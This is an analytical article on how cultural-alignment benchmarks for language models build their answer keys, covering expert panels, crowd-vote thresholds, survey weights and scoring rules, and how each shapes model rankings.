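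OpenAI does not report how often its reviewers disagreed, about weights or anything else. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark in law and finance, does report a figure for agreement. An independent expert marked every criterion in each finished set "agree" or "disagree", and the experts agreed on the criteria's validity 93.9% of the time. This probably overstates how much experts agree, since it is easier to accept a criterion than to think of the same one unprompted.

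### Keeping the questions that models fail

The third step, adversarial filtering, keeps a benchmark from being too easy when it is released. OpenAI filtered with GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5. But filtering also makes it harder to compare models.

Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each answer 600 of 1,000 draft questions acceptably, with 450 in common. If the benchmark's makers keep only the 400 questions that A failed, A scores zero, while B gets 150 right and scores 37.5%. IndQA's filter is milder because it depended on several models and the criteria allow partial credit, but it also favors models that weren't used for filtering. OpenAI acknowledges that this could put its own models at a disadvantage against other companies'.

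The Indian education site Adda247 lists launch scores of 34.9% for GPT-5, 34.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 28.1% for o3, 20.3% for GPT-4o and 12.1% for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-5 may have been further ahead of Gemini than this, but nobody can tell how far without scores on the discarded questions.

OpenAI intends to use IndQA mainly to track progress within a family of models, and filtering affects that too. If B were A's successor, the score would rise from zero to 37.5% without any improvement in the model. Some of GPT-5's lead over o3 could have arisen this way, because GPT-5 was used for only some of the filtering. But filtering can't explain all the progress, because GPT-4 Turbo wasn't among the filtering models and still scored lowest.

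Filtering can also increase the share of questions with bad answer keys. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 draft questions have an answer that only their author would give. Models fail all 50, along with 380 of the 950 sound questions. The filter keeps the 430 questions that models failed, so the share with a bad key rises from 5% to almost 12%. Peer review should remove some of these, so it matters more that figures on reviewers' disagreement are missing.

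### One norm from profile to label

NormAd, the benchmark of everyday etiquette in 75 countries, takes its norms, and therefore its expertise, from Cultural Atlas, an online reference work of country profiles (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, *NORMAD*, 2025). The Australian broadcaster SBS and two partner organisations created Cultural Atlas in 2016 to educate the public and improve social cohesion in Australia, according to its *About* page. According to its *Our Process* page, researchers draft a profile from published sources and interview people from the culture, then community members and academics review the text, and SBS gives final approval.

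The profile of India, Scroope, in *Indian Culture*, includes a rule about passing things by hand. This is how it became a test item:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Profile | "Objects are generally passed with one's right hand or both hands" |
| Rule of thumb | "Objects should generally be passed with the right hand or both hands" |
| Value | Respect for others, shown by keeping to traditional etiquette |
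| Story | At a dinner, Alice offers Mark a plate of food with her right hand. Is this socially acceptable? |
| Label | Yes |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the rule, the value and the story. Rao and colleagues told it in advance which label each story should have: "yes" if the story followed a norm, "no" if it broke one, or "neutral" if the country's norm didn't apply. They asked for three stories per label for each country and type of etiquette. Another version of GPT-4 checked that each story fitted its rule. After further checks, 2,633 stories remained.

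In the second row, "are" has become "should" because the instructions required GPT-4 Turbo to write every rule as a prescription, with openings such as "One must" or "It is okay to". The change does little harm here, since the profile also warns against ever passing an object with the left hand alone. But the same instruction would turn a plain description of a habit into a duty.

The instructions also defined a rule of thumb as an action that is appropriate in the country and inappropriate in others. This definition favours unusual customs, but not every rule meets it. Offering a plate with the right hand is acceptable almost anywhere, so a model can get Alice's story right without knowing anything about India. When the prompt named only the country, the best models were right on 75% of "yes" stories, 43% of "no" stories and 26% of neutral ones. Rao and colleagues suspect that models tend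 to agree with whatever they are shown. Stories like Alice's, in which ordinary politeness gives the correct answer, could be another reason for the higher score on "yes" stories.

The label omits the profile's main caveat. Scroope begins by warning that ideas of respectful behaviour differ among India's regions, language groups and religions, and advises readers who are unsure to ask. The label cannot record these differences, whereas *Common to Whom?* (2026), for example, records separate answers for five regions of India. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that Cultural Atlas captures only the dominant account of each country.

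### What the checks on NormAd establish

NormAd's labels existed before anyone voted on them, although AlKhamissi and colleagues fault the benchmark for relying on majority votes. Rao and colleagues later had crowd workers from the United States, Mexico and India check a sample of 300 items, with three workers on each. Majorities confirmed the label in 87% of cases and the link between the rule and the Cultural Atlas text in 86%. Agreement among the workers was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.56.

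These checks show that the labels follow from the text. A worker in Ohio can confirm that a story about Egypt matches an Egyptian rule without having met an Egyptian. A second test also shows that the labels follow from the text. Two Indian graduate students saw the rule alongside each of 480 stories and matched the label 95.6% of the time.

Only one check compared the labels with the judgments of people from the countries concerned. Three graduate students each from India, China and South Korea judged 12 stories about their own country. They were given the value as a hint, but not the rule. Their majority answers matched the labels 91.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but it covers only 36 stories and three of the 75 countries. Individual students also disagreed quite often, including the Indian students, whose majority answer still usually matched the label. Krippendorff's alpha was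 0.60 for South Korea, 0.53 for China and only 0.24 for India, although Fleiss' kappa, a similar coefficient, was higher for India, at 0.41.

The profiles draw on fairly few people. Mosaica, which produces them, reports interviews with more than 200 community members for the Cultural Atlas, or about three for each of the 70-odd cultures if the number is close to 200. The editors chose the cultures by the size of their migrant populations in Australia, and contributors are mostly based there, according to the Cultural Atlas *FAQ* page, so some content may reflect an Australian context. Emigrants may also remember customs as they were when they left. The profiles are written for outsiders, and such advice is naturally cautious because a foreigner who follows the strictest version of a custom will offend nobody. Locals may be far more relaxed with each other.

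### One source behind several benchmarks

Later benchmarks have reused the same material. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) used the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to turn Cultural Atlas profiles into 9,261 scenarios on 75 countries. *CCBENCH* (2026), which tests answers to health questions, draws on Mosaica's health profiles. The three benchmarks are therefore not independent tests, since an error or outdated claim in a profile can reappear in each.

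Arif and colleagues also give the source more authority by calling the profile's version of a custom the "true norm" and testing whether models keep to it when the prompt states the opposite. For Indonesia, the true norm is that people don't open gifts immediately, and the contradictory norm is that they do. Three models chose the option that fitted the profile in 75.6% to 87.3% of cases when the prompt named only the country, but in 29.1% to 44.0% when it also included the contradictory norm. Further training on the profile's answers made the models much more resistant to the contradictory norm, and 85% to 93% of their free-text answers then followed the profile despite it.

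Protecting models from false claims in retrieved documents is a sensible aim, but a statement that contradicts the profile might also come from an Indonesian user whose family does open presents at once. Arif and colleagues accept that customs vary within countries and describe the profiles as preferences, not universal truths. Even so, a model trained to follow the profile may favor it over what the user says.

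### What experts add

A panel's clearest advantage is knowledge that outsiders lack and the web covers poorly. One question in CAB-Igbo, a benchmark on the Igbo people of southern Nigeria, is how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five pieces. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, 2026) built the benchmark's 296 questions from community sources. Igbo linguists checked the language, and native speakers checked the content. The researchers contrast these questions with an item in BLEnD about the main dish for Thanksgiving in Northern Nigeria. Anyone from the region would have rejected that item because people there don't celebrate Thanksgiving.

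Experts can also test whether a model understands the reason for a custom. CAB-Igbo presents each question twice, once with four options and once without options, when the model has to explain its answer. Llama 3.3 70B picked the right option 99% of the time in English. But when a native speaker graded the explanations, most models showed a severe lack of cultural knowledge in both English and Igbo.

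Grading criteria are particularly useful for indirect speech. In Saudi Arabia, a phrase that literally means "may God whiten your face" is a compliment about honour, not skin. Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluency*, had native Saudi experts write 31 questions of this kind. The experts set the criteria for a good answer before seeing the replies to be graded, then deducted points for errors, so scores could be negative. Kimi K3 averaged 53.1%, GPT-5.6 52.6%, Gemini 3.7 50.7% and Claude Opus 5 42.7%. Outright fabrication made up only 11.2% of the errors. The most common type, at 37.3%, was misleading framing, such as the wrong level of formality, which a single-label key would rarely detect.

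The benchmark trades size for depth, with only 31 questions. Because scores also varied widely between questions, each model's average has a standard error of three to six percentage points. The order of the top three models is therefore close to meaningless.

### Whose view the experts give

The experts OpenAI describes include a Telugu actor with more than 750 films, a chess grandmaster, an award-winning Malayalam poet and a professor who specialises in the temples of Odisha. The professor is a better source on Odishan temples than a random sample of Indians. But IndQA also covers everyday life, food and religion, and a poet has no more authority than a bus driver on whether a guest should accept tea. Panel members must have native-level English, which excludes most Indians, and choosing prizewinners and professors narrows the panel further. These experts may well know how poorer or rural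 households live, but the selection process doesn't ensure it. The panel does have some variety, as one member campaigns for caste equality.

Individual experts can have a lot of influence. IndQA covers 12 languages and 10 domains, with an average of about two experts and 19 questions for each of the 120 combinations. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) found that even in SimpleQA, a larger OpenAI benchmark, one contributor's preoccupation with Colombian founding dates accounted for about 117 of the 4,326 factual questions (2.70%). These questions made the benchmark's coverage of poorer countries look better than it was.

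Where a panel covers several countries, its members' origins matter too. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025) criticises a benchmark whose makers treated quoting films as a feature of Arab culture in general, although both of their examples were in Egyptian Arabic. Experts also differ in strictness. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026), which uses expert grades mainly to test automated judges, models did substantially better on Egyptian questions than on Iraqi ones. But the Egyptian and Iraqi experts weren't equally lenient, so part of the difference may come from the graders. Only one expert graded each reply, so we can't tell how far a second Iraqi expert would have agreed with the first.

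### Disagreement before sign-off

Most of these benchmarks don't report how often their experts disagreed, and the figures that exist come largely from native speakers or professional annotators, not from panels of scholars. For *PerCul* (Moosavi Monazzah, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on Iran, one group of native Persian speakers proposed 709 topics and a different group assessed them. *PerCul* kept only the 556 topics on which the assessors agreed completely, which excluded more than a fifth of those proposed.

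Professionals don't always agree even on whether a question is cultural. For *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three professional annotators per language, all native speakers, judged whether each of 100 existing test questions depended on culture. All three agreed on 91% of the questions in Estonian but only 65% in Norwegian.

Annotators for *Surfacing the Unsaid* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of implied attitudes, had to decide what a speaker felt but didn't say. The largest share of their disagreements, 20.9%, concerned whether a neutral-sounding remark was accommodating or covertly negative. Another 9.1% concerned whether a positive remark was sincere or merely polite. These are shares of all disagreements, so they don't measure how often annotators disagreed, but they indicate that native speakers split most on the kind of indirect meaning the benchmark is supposed to test.

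Benchmark makers usually resolve such splits before they publish. Uzor and colleagues changed or removed items on which Igbo speakers couldn't agree. For *BanglaSocialBench* (2026), a test of social interaction in Bangladesh, two lead annotators weighed the competing answers and settled the label through discussion. Removing disputed items makes the culture look more unanimous than it is, while settling them keeps the items but replaces the disagreement with the lead annotators' view. Either choice may be right in a particular case, for instance when a dissenter has misread the question, but someone using the finished key can't tell whether it was.

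Publishing annotators' disagreements takes little effort. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can distinguish universal norms from those of a particular culture, publishes all three votes on each of its 3,323 norms. It marks the 85 norms with a two-to-one split and offers labels in proportion to the votes. The votes on the other 97.44% were unanimous, but this may partly reflect the procedure: annotators confirmed or rejected a label they were shown, and the makers had first removed norms with too little support.

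The type of question also affects agreement. Pairs of native speakers who reviewed *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several countries, gave the same answer 92.7% to 98.1% of the time on yes-or-no checks, such as whether an item sounded natural. When they rated cultural sensitivity from one to five, the average weighted kappa was only 0.50. The two statistics aren't directly comparable, but a panel that reports only its yes-or-no checks will tend to overstate how much its members agree.

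### Experts and lay people on the same questions

Putting the same questions to an expert panel and a broad sample of the public would test whether experts distort a country's norms. No cultural-alignment benchmark appears to have published such a comparison. The Bangladeshi study of birth attendants and lay women is a partial precedent, but it concerned medical beliefs.

The nearest substitute is a human baseline, in which a few local people take the finished test. On PerCul, lay people matched the key 93% of the time, after the makers had removed every topic that divided the assessors. On an Indonesian benchmark in *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026), three Indonesian graduates answered all 7,795 questions and matched the key only 70.0% of the time. For each question, they had to work out which province a description referred to and then choose among three answers. They identified the province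 95.1% of the time, so most of their errors came in the second step.

The baseline may be low because the graduates did not know the customs of distant provinces, in which case the key contains the rare knowledge that makes experts worth consulting. It may also be low because the key is wrong or records only one of several customs. Consensus theory suggests checking how the wrong answers are distributed. They should scatter across the options if people are guessing, and cluster on one if they know a different custom. Three graduates are too few to settle this for any one question, but a larger group could show which of the panel's answers need rechecking.

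## What do small groups of crowd annotators put into the answer key?

A crowd benchmark replaces the panel's discussion with a vote. Usually about five people answer each question, without conferring. Benchmark makers often recruit them through Prolific, a website where members of the public do paid surveys. Five people are a tiny sample of a country, and the rules for counting their votes can affect the answer key as much as the votes themselves.

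### How two benchmarks count votes

For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to describe things people do in their country, such as Singaporeans' habit of reserving a seat with a packet of tissues. An AI assistant turned each description into a question with four options, and the annotators could rewrite the question to make it harder for a model. This produced over 3,000 usable questions. The team then put each question to five Prolific members who had the right nationality and had mainly lived in the region before turning 18. These members could tick several options, say that none was correct, or say that they didn't know. An option counted as correct if at least four of the five ticked it, and the team dropped any question without such an option. This removed at least 43% of the questions, leaving 1,696.

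For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked people from 16 countries and regions the same 500 questions, and respondents wrote up to three short answers of their own to each. If someone didn't know the answer, the team normally asked another person until it had five valid responses. One or two local reviewers then removed answers based on a misunderstanding of the question and merged variants such as "go to bed" and "sleep".

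BLEnD has two versions with different answer keys. In the short-answer version, a model's reply is correct if it contains any annotator's answer. In the multiple-choice version, the correct option is the answer with the most votes. For this version, the team dropped questions on which every answer had only one vote and questions that more than three annotators couldn't answer. It also dropped a question for every country if annotators in any one country had marked it as not applicable to their culture.

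On average, the most popular answer in BLEnD got 3.16 votes out of five, with a low of 2.78 in Northern Nigeria and a high of 3.50 in South Korea. A typical BLEnD question would therefore fail CulturalBench's four-of-five rule. People who write their own answers, as BLEnD's annotators did, will match less often than people who tick boxes, so the lower agreement doesn't mean that BLEnD's annotators disagreed more about their cultures.

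### Several acceptable answers

BLEnD's annotators gave kebabs, burgers and fish and chips two votes each when asked what street food people in the UK like. The short-answer version accepts all three. When a question has several correct answers, the multiple-choice version has a separate item for each. It takes its wrong options from other countries' answers, after GPT-4 has removed any that resemble an answer from the target country. A model therefore shouldn't lose a point for choosing an answer that only a minority of the British annotators gave. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung et al., 2026) extended BLEnD to 33 pairs of languages and cultures, again with five local speakers for each new pair. But its reviewers flagged multiple-choice questions for removal if they had more than one correct answer.

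CulturalBench keeps such questions, and 142 of its 1,696 have several correct answers. But its threshold can count common answers as wrong. In the benchmark's harder version, a model has to judge each of the four options true or false and get all four right. Suppose all five Chinese annotators tick chopsticks as an everyday utensil and three of them also tick spoons. Spoons count as false, so a model that accepts both fails the question. If one more annotator had ticked spoons, the same model would have passed.

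Chiu and colleagues tested models that are well behind the current leaders. The models averaged 49.6% on questions with one correct answer and 20.9% on questions with several, a gap that Chiu and colleagues attribute to models' tendency to settle on a single answer. People's scores fell by only 6.1 points, which supports this explanation, but options just below the threshold probably account for some of the models' errors.

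A drawback of BLEnD's more generous rule is that one person's answer can count as much as a unanimous one. For the most popular indoor sport in Northern Nigeria, one annotator wrote football and another wrote riddles, and a model gets credit for either. The rule also makes some countries easier than others. American annotators gave an average of 4.38 different answers per question and Ethiopians 2.55, so a model has more ways to be right about the United States. Models averaged 79.22% on American questions in English and 12.18% on Ethiopian questions in Amharic. The number of accepted answers can explain only a little of that gap. Annotators gave 4.65 answers per question for Assam and 2.83 for South Korea, yet GPT-4 scored 49% on Assam and 81% on South Korea.

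### Five votes in a divided country

Suppose 60% of a country's adults think a guest should refuse the first offer of food, and 40% think she should accept. A benchmark's makers pick five adults at random and ask each for their own view. The chance that exactly *k* of them say "refuse" is

P(*k*) = C(5, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(5 − *k*)

where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of five. The table shows what two common rules do with each result.

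| Votes for "refuse" | Probability | Key under a simple majority | Key under a four-of-five rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 4 | 25.9% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 3 | 34.6% | Refuse | None (item dropped) |
| 2 | 23.0% | Accept | None (item dropped) |
| 1 | 7.7% | Accept | Accept |
| 0 | 1.0% | Accept | Accept |

On such questions, a simple majority gives the country's majority answer 68% of the time. The four-of-five rule labels only 42% of them, and about one in five of those labels (8.7 out of 42.4) is the minority's answer. A model that gave the country's majority answer every time would therefore score 68% under a simple majority and 79% under the stricter rule, and every answer marked wrong would be a mistake in the answer key.

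More annotators would help. With 25, a simple majority matches the country's majority answer about 85% of the time, and with 101 it does so about 98% of the time. Even then, a single label marks the answer of the other 40% of the country as wrong.

These figures assume that annotators report their own views. Most questions in both benchmarks are about what people in the country do, and a well-informed annotator can report the majority's habit without sharing it. Five such annotators would do better than 68%. But someone whose friends all accept food immediately may believe that everyone does. BLEnD's instructions don't discourage this, since they ask for answers from the annotator's own cultural background and state that no answer is correct or incorrect.

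### What the threshold removes

An agreement threshold makes a country look more united than it is, as does an expert panel that removes disputed items. Suppose a benchmark starts with 500 questions that split the country 90 to 10 and 500 that split it 60 to 40. The four-of-five rule keeps about 460 of the first group and 212 of the second, so the second group's share of the benchmark falls from 50% to 32%. In the 60-to-40 questions that remain, the winning answer has 84% of the annotators' votes on average, so someone who saw only the finished benchmark could not tell how divided the country is on them.

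If people in each country split 70 to 30 on every question, the rule would remove 44% of the questions, close to the share CulturalBench actually lost. But some questions dropped out for other reasons, such as having no correct option or asking about something the annotators had never heard of.

Regional customs are particularly likely to disappear because annotators from other parts of the country may not know them. Questions about Wales initially failed because annotators elsewhere in the UK didn't know the answers. Chiu and colleagues kept some of these questions by sending them to people living in Wales, and did the same for specific groups in the United States. They couldn't do this for most other countries because Prolific didn't let them select annotators that narrowly. The Indian benchmark *Common to Whom?*, by contrast, collects answers region by region from the start.

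Under BLEnD's guidelines, question writers were to avoid stereotypical topics, such as who bears more responsibility for looking after children at home. This is a sensible precaution against collecting prejudice, but it also means that annotators never vote on some of the norms people in a country are most likely to disagree about.

People scored 92.4% on CulturalBench, but they were scored only on questions that had already passed the agreement rule. This human baseline therefore doesn't measure how often people in a country agree about its customs in general.

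### Who the annotators are

The calculation above also assumes that the five people are a random sample of adults, which they aren't. This table covers six of the eight countries for which Myung and colleagues recruited through Prolific.

| Country | Annotators | Under 30 | 50 or over | Bachelor's degree or higher | Always lived in the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 119 | 13% | 39% | 65% | 76% |
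| United States | 87 | 37% | 26% | 66% | 55% |
| Mexico | 86 | 59% | 6% | 80% | 76% |
| China | 59 | 64% | 7% | 90% | 2% |
| Iran | 50 | 48% | 0% | 84% | 8% |
| Indonesia | 40 | 45% | 8% | 78% | 5% |

Only one of the 59 Chinese annotators had always lived in China. All had spent at least half their lives there, and some may have studied abroad for a year or two and gone home. Others are probably emigrants, whose knowledge of everyday life in China may be years old.

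In the other eight places, Myung and colleagues recruited five people directly, and the same five answered all 500 questions. In Azerbaijan and West Java, all five were under 30. In Ethiopia all five were men, and in Assam all five were women. Three of the five North Koreans had spent less than half their lives in North Korea. One person's odd habits can affect the whole key when the same five people answer every question, but only a few questions when dozens of annotators share the work. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators were few and sometimes came from the same locality.

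CulturalBench's annotators were also young in many regions. In North Africa, 69% were under 30, 53% were students and fewer than 1% were 50 or over. In Northern Europe, 15% were under 30 and 30% were 50 or over. The benchmark is entirely in English, so its annotators had to read English well.

Prolific's membership influences which cultures have an answer key. Chiu and colleagues included only regions with at least ten active annotators on the site, and Bangladesh, with a population of about 170 million, had fewer than 30. For the new parts of BLEnD, Ousidhoum and colleagues used Prolific for Japanese, French and Australian English. For languages with few speakers on the site, the researcher in charge of each language found the annotators. This adds languages that Prolific would leave out, but the people one researcher can find may well resemble that researcher.

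A skewed sample is worse than a small one because adding people doesn't correct the skew. Suppose the country still splits 60 to 40 in favour of refusing food, but its young graduates split 40 to 60. A majority vote among five young graduates would match the country's majority answer only 32% of the time, and a vote among 101 would match it about 2% of the time. National surveys address this problem with broader samples and demographic weights.

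### Does background change the answer?

Most research on this question concerns offensive language, where annotators decide whether a comment is toxic, hateful or sexist. *NUTMEG* (2025) cites a 2022 finding that conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites 2024 work by Davani and colleagues in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture did. But *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) describes a comparison by Lee and colleagues in which annotators from different countries disagreed because they interpreted sarcasm differently and had personal biases on divisive topics.

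The evidence on ordinary demographic categories is less consistent. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) notes that some studies find significant correlations between annotators' demographics and their labels, while others find very little, especially for gender. A panel with equal numbers of men and women could therefore still be unbalanced on the trait that matters most, such as politics or religion.

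Few datasets provide enough information to check what their annotators put into the answer key. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that 78 datasets (more than half) reported nothing about their annotators' demographics, and only three reported political leanings. Forty-eight datasets used simple majority voting, and nine discarded items on which annotators disagreed.

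Even detailed reporting of who the annotators were doesn't help much when the panel is tiny. For *GENDIS* (2026), three annotators each from India, Kenya and Nigeria labelled YouTube comments about gender from their own countries. The Indians were all in their twenties, while the Nigerians were between 30 and 49, so any difference between the two teams' standards might be due to age rather than nationality. *GENDIS* warns that its panels are too small to attribute disagreement to particular characteristics, and five people per country would hardly be better.

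Findings about offensive comments may not apply to table manners. How people think a guest should behave may depend little on their politics and a lot on their age. One fairly cheap test would be to give BLEnD's questions to a second group of annotators, all over 50, and count how many of the top answers change.

### Telling mistakes from disagreement

If three annotators say a guest should refuse food and two say she should accept it, the two may be mistaken or may follow a different custom. The question may also be ambiguous because it doesn't say whether the guest is a stranger or the host's sister. Benchmark designers should discard mistaken answers, record both answers where customs differ, and rewrite ambiguous questions, but the vote count alone doesn't show which of these is needed.

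Paying annotators can add to the mistakes. BLEnD let annotators answer "I don't know" but warned that the team could reject their work if they overused the option, which gave them a reason to guess. *Beyond Consensus* notes that some annotators choose labels to maximise their pay.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate these influences with a model from psychological testing. In its basic form, the label that annotator *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t* is

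Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the item's true label, β_j is error due to the item's difficulty or ambiguity, ρ_i is the annotator's stable tendency, and σ_ijt is noise that varies between occasions, such as from tiredness. In one of their examples, an annotator correctly marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true, then marks it false the second time. In another, two annotators judge a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures. One marks it true both times and the other false both times, because only one has medical expertise.

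Asking people twice can therefore identify noise. If one of the two annotators who said "accept" changes her answer a month later, her first vote is weak evidence of what she thinks. If the other repeats his, he probably meant it, but he could be consistently mistaken, like the annotator without medical training, or describing a different custom. The basic model can't represent a different custom because it allows only one true label per item. Chew and colleagues add a version in which the true label can vary between annotators, and a way to judge which version better suits a given task.

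Software for cleaning crowd data can easily confuse real disagreement with noise. Many of the methods that *NUTMEG* reviews infer each annotator's competence from the pattern of labels and treat unusual labels as errors or spam. A careful annotator from a minority region could then look incompetent, much as a member of a smaller group can in cultural consensus theory. *NUTMEG* notes that little research has tried to reduce noise while preserving real disagreement.

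One way to separate real variation from error is to ask annotators for their reasons. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators explain every label they gave to 500 pairs of English sentences. The task was to decide whether one sentence followed from the other. In a second round, the annotators judged whether each explanation was a valid reason for its label. An unusual label with a valid reason counts as real variation, and any label without one counts as an error. The annotators wrote 1,933 explanations and made 7,732 judgements, four for each explanation, so the method takes far more work than a vote.

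If an annotator explained an answer about the guest's plate of food with "I assumed she was the host's sister", that would show the question was ambiguous, while "in my village, refusing is an insult" would be evidence of a second custom. But somebody still has to judge these reasons. Readers can check for themselves whether one English sentence follows from another, but four graduates from the capital may reject the villager's explanation simply because they have never been to the village.

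## What do national surveys measure, and how does the scoring rule change the result?

An answer key that keeps a national survey's full response distribution can show how divided a country is. But a model usually gives one answer per question, so researchers need a rule for scoring that answer against the distribution. The rule they choose can almost reverse the ranking of the models.

For the South Korean benchmark *KorNAT*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,174 Koreans on 4,000 questions about social values and scored seven models against the answers in three ways. The dataset has passed a government-backed quality review, and Lee and colleagues note that it will need regular updates because it describes Korea in 2023.

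### From news stories to a survey

The questions came from 1,644 keywords. Most were frequent words in Korean news between August 2022 and July 2023, and 125 concerned social conflicts, such as those over gender, age or wealth. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote questions from each keyword and a related news article, and 34 graduates revised them. Respondents chose one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each question received 219 answers on average, about 22 from each of ten age-and-gender groups.

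KorNAT includes questions on whether the authorities should publish the movements of monkeypox patients and whether a court should shorten a drunk driver's sentence because of a chronic illness. These concern opinions on public policy, though at least one other question is closer to a matter of fact (whether the national pension fund had a bad year because it took too many risks). A model could therefore do badly on KorNAT and still correctly describe how a Korean guest ought to behave.

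The choice of topics also lowers agreement. Lee and colleagues looked for controversies and left out values that nearly everyone accepts, such as the prohibition of murder. CulturalBench's four-of-five rule raises agreement instead.

To catch careless respondents, Lee and colleagues included trick questions, such as whether the respondent knew every type of grasshopper in the world. They also asked a question about the university entrance exam twice, in different words. Respondents answered the repeated question fairly consistently (kappa 0.654), but agreement between respondents was only 0.127. Most of the disagreement is therefore probably real, although the 0.654 covers a single topic and comes from a survey that rejected inconsistent respondents.

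### Weighting the answers

Survey weights make under-represented groups count for more. A group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

Suppose half of a country's adults are under 40, but 80 of a survey's 100 respondents are. When asked whether a guest should refuse the first offer of food, 24 of the 80 younger respondents and 16 of the 20 older ones say yes, which is 40% of the sample. To match the population's age split, each younger respondent gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each older one a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted share who say yes is (24 × 0.625 + 16 × 2.5)/100 = 55%, so the majority answer changes from no to yes.

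In KorNAT, people aged 60 and over make up 19.96% of the population but 11.47% of the respondents, so their weight is 1.74. Lee and colleagues calculate similar weights for education, region and income and multiply all the weights together. They also correct for how many people in each age-and-gender group answered each question.

Weighting assumes that respondents resemble the people in their group who didn't take part. Koreans in their seventies who do paid surveys online may not have typical opinions for their age, and giving them more weight doesn't correct for that. Multiplying separate weights for age and education can also correct for the same gap twice. Older Koreans tend to have less schooling, so an older respondent who left school early is weighted up once for age and again for education.

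The income weights are a bigger problem. Respondents who earn over 100 million won a year have a weight of 19.40, and those who earn under 30 million have a weight of 0.44, so one high earner counts as much as 44 otherwise similar low earners. Only 58 of the 6,174 respondents are in the top bracket. If they answered as many questions as everyone else, a typical question has about two answers from them, and the income weights alone give those two people 18% of the total weight.

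A standard approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. By this formula, the income weights reduce 219 answers to the equivalent of about 45. Lee and colleagues report an average margin of error of 5.5 percentage points, but they calculate it from the unweighted number of answers. With 45 answers, the same calculation gives about 12 points. The weights may also be based on mismatched income measures, since the population figures put 17.8% of Koreans above 100 million won, which looks more like household income than personal income.

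Weighting barely changes most of the models' scores, but it raises the highest possible score under the first of the three scoring rules from 0.421 to 0.450. Some of that increase may be noise, because one option is more likely to get a large share by chance when a few people carry much of the weight.

### Three scores for the same answers

Suppose the weighted answers to a question are 10% "strongly disagree", 20% "disagree", 20% "neutral", 40% "agree" and 10% "strongly agree". Lee and colleagues' three scores treat a model's answer as follows:

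- The first score is the share of people who gave the same answer. "Agree" earns 0.40 and "neutral" earns 0.20.
- The second score merges the two "agree" options and the two "disagree" options. "Agree" now earns 0.50 and "neutral" still earns 0.20.
- The third score keeps all five options if more than half of the people are on one side. Otherwise "neutral" earns 1 and every other answer earns nothing. Exactly half are on the "agree" side here, so "agree" earns 0. If one more person in a hundred moved from "neutral" to "agree", "agree" would earn 0.41 and "neutral" 0.19.

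Even a perfect model can't score close to 1, because Koreans disagree with one another on these questions. The highest possible averages on the three scores are 0.450, 0.626 and 0.625. The table lists the models' results with all the weights applied, sorted by the first score.

| | First score | Second score | Third score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attainable | 0.450 | 0.626 | 0.625 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.331 | 0.532 | 0.302 |
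| Gemini Pro | 0.303 | 0.513 | 0.312 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.290 | 0.435 | 0.315 |
| Claude-1 | 0.286 | 0.407 | 0.321 |
| GPT-4 | 0.260 | 0.448 | 0.300 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.414 |
| Llama-2 | 0.252 | 0.315 | 0.370 |
| Always "neutral" | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.388 |

Google's PaLM-2 leads on the first two scores. On the third, it falls well below a program that always answers "neutral", and the Korean model HyperCLOVA X leads. The two models with the lowest first scores have the two highest third scores. These models date from around 2023, so the table doesn't show how current ones would rank, but changing the scoring rule could also reorder any models that differ in how readily they take sides.

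Lee and colleagues defend the third score by arguing that "neutral" may suit a question on which no opinion is clearly preferred. But people can be divided on a question without being neutral about it. "Neutral" was the leading answer on only 20 of the 4,000 questions, yet the third score makes it the only correct answer on about three in ten. An AI company might reasonably want its assistant to stay out of such disputes, but the score would then reflect a standard for how an assistant should behave rather than what Koreans think.

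Lee and colleagues also showed 107 Koreans pairs of replies from PaLM-2 and Llama-2, with reasons. On 94 of 100 questions, more than half preferred PaLM-2's reply. Lee and colleagues take this as support for their measure, but it supports only the first two scores and counts against the third, on which Llama-2 scores higher than PaLM-2 (0.370 to 0.302). The respondents may also have been judging how well each model argued.

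Refusals make the comparison less even. GPT-4 declined to answer about 14% of the questions and Claude-1 about 12%, and Lee and colleagues scored each model only on the questions it answered.

### Why the most common answer beats an exact match

The first score looks as if it rewards a model for resembling the population, but it rewards the most common answer. In the example above, a model that always chooses "agree" earns 0.40. Suppose another model answers the question many times and gives each answer exactly as often as Koreans do. Its average score is

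0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.26

A model that reproduces the country's distribution of answers exactly scores lower than one that always gives the most common answer. This holds whenever one answer is more common than the others, because each less common answer the model gives lowers its average score.

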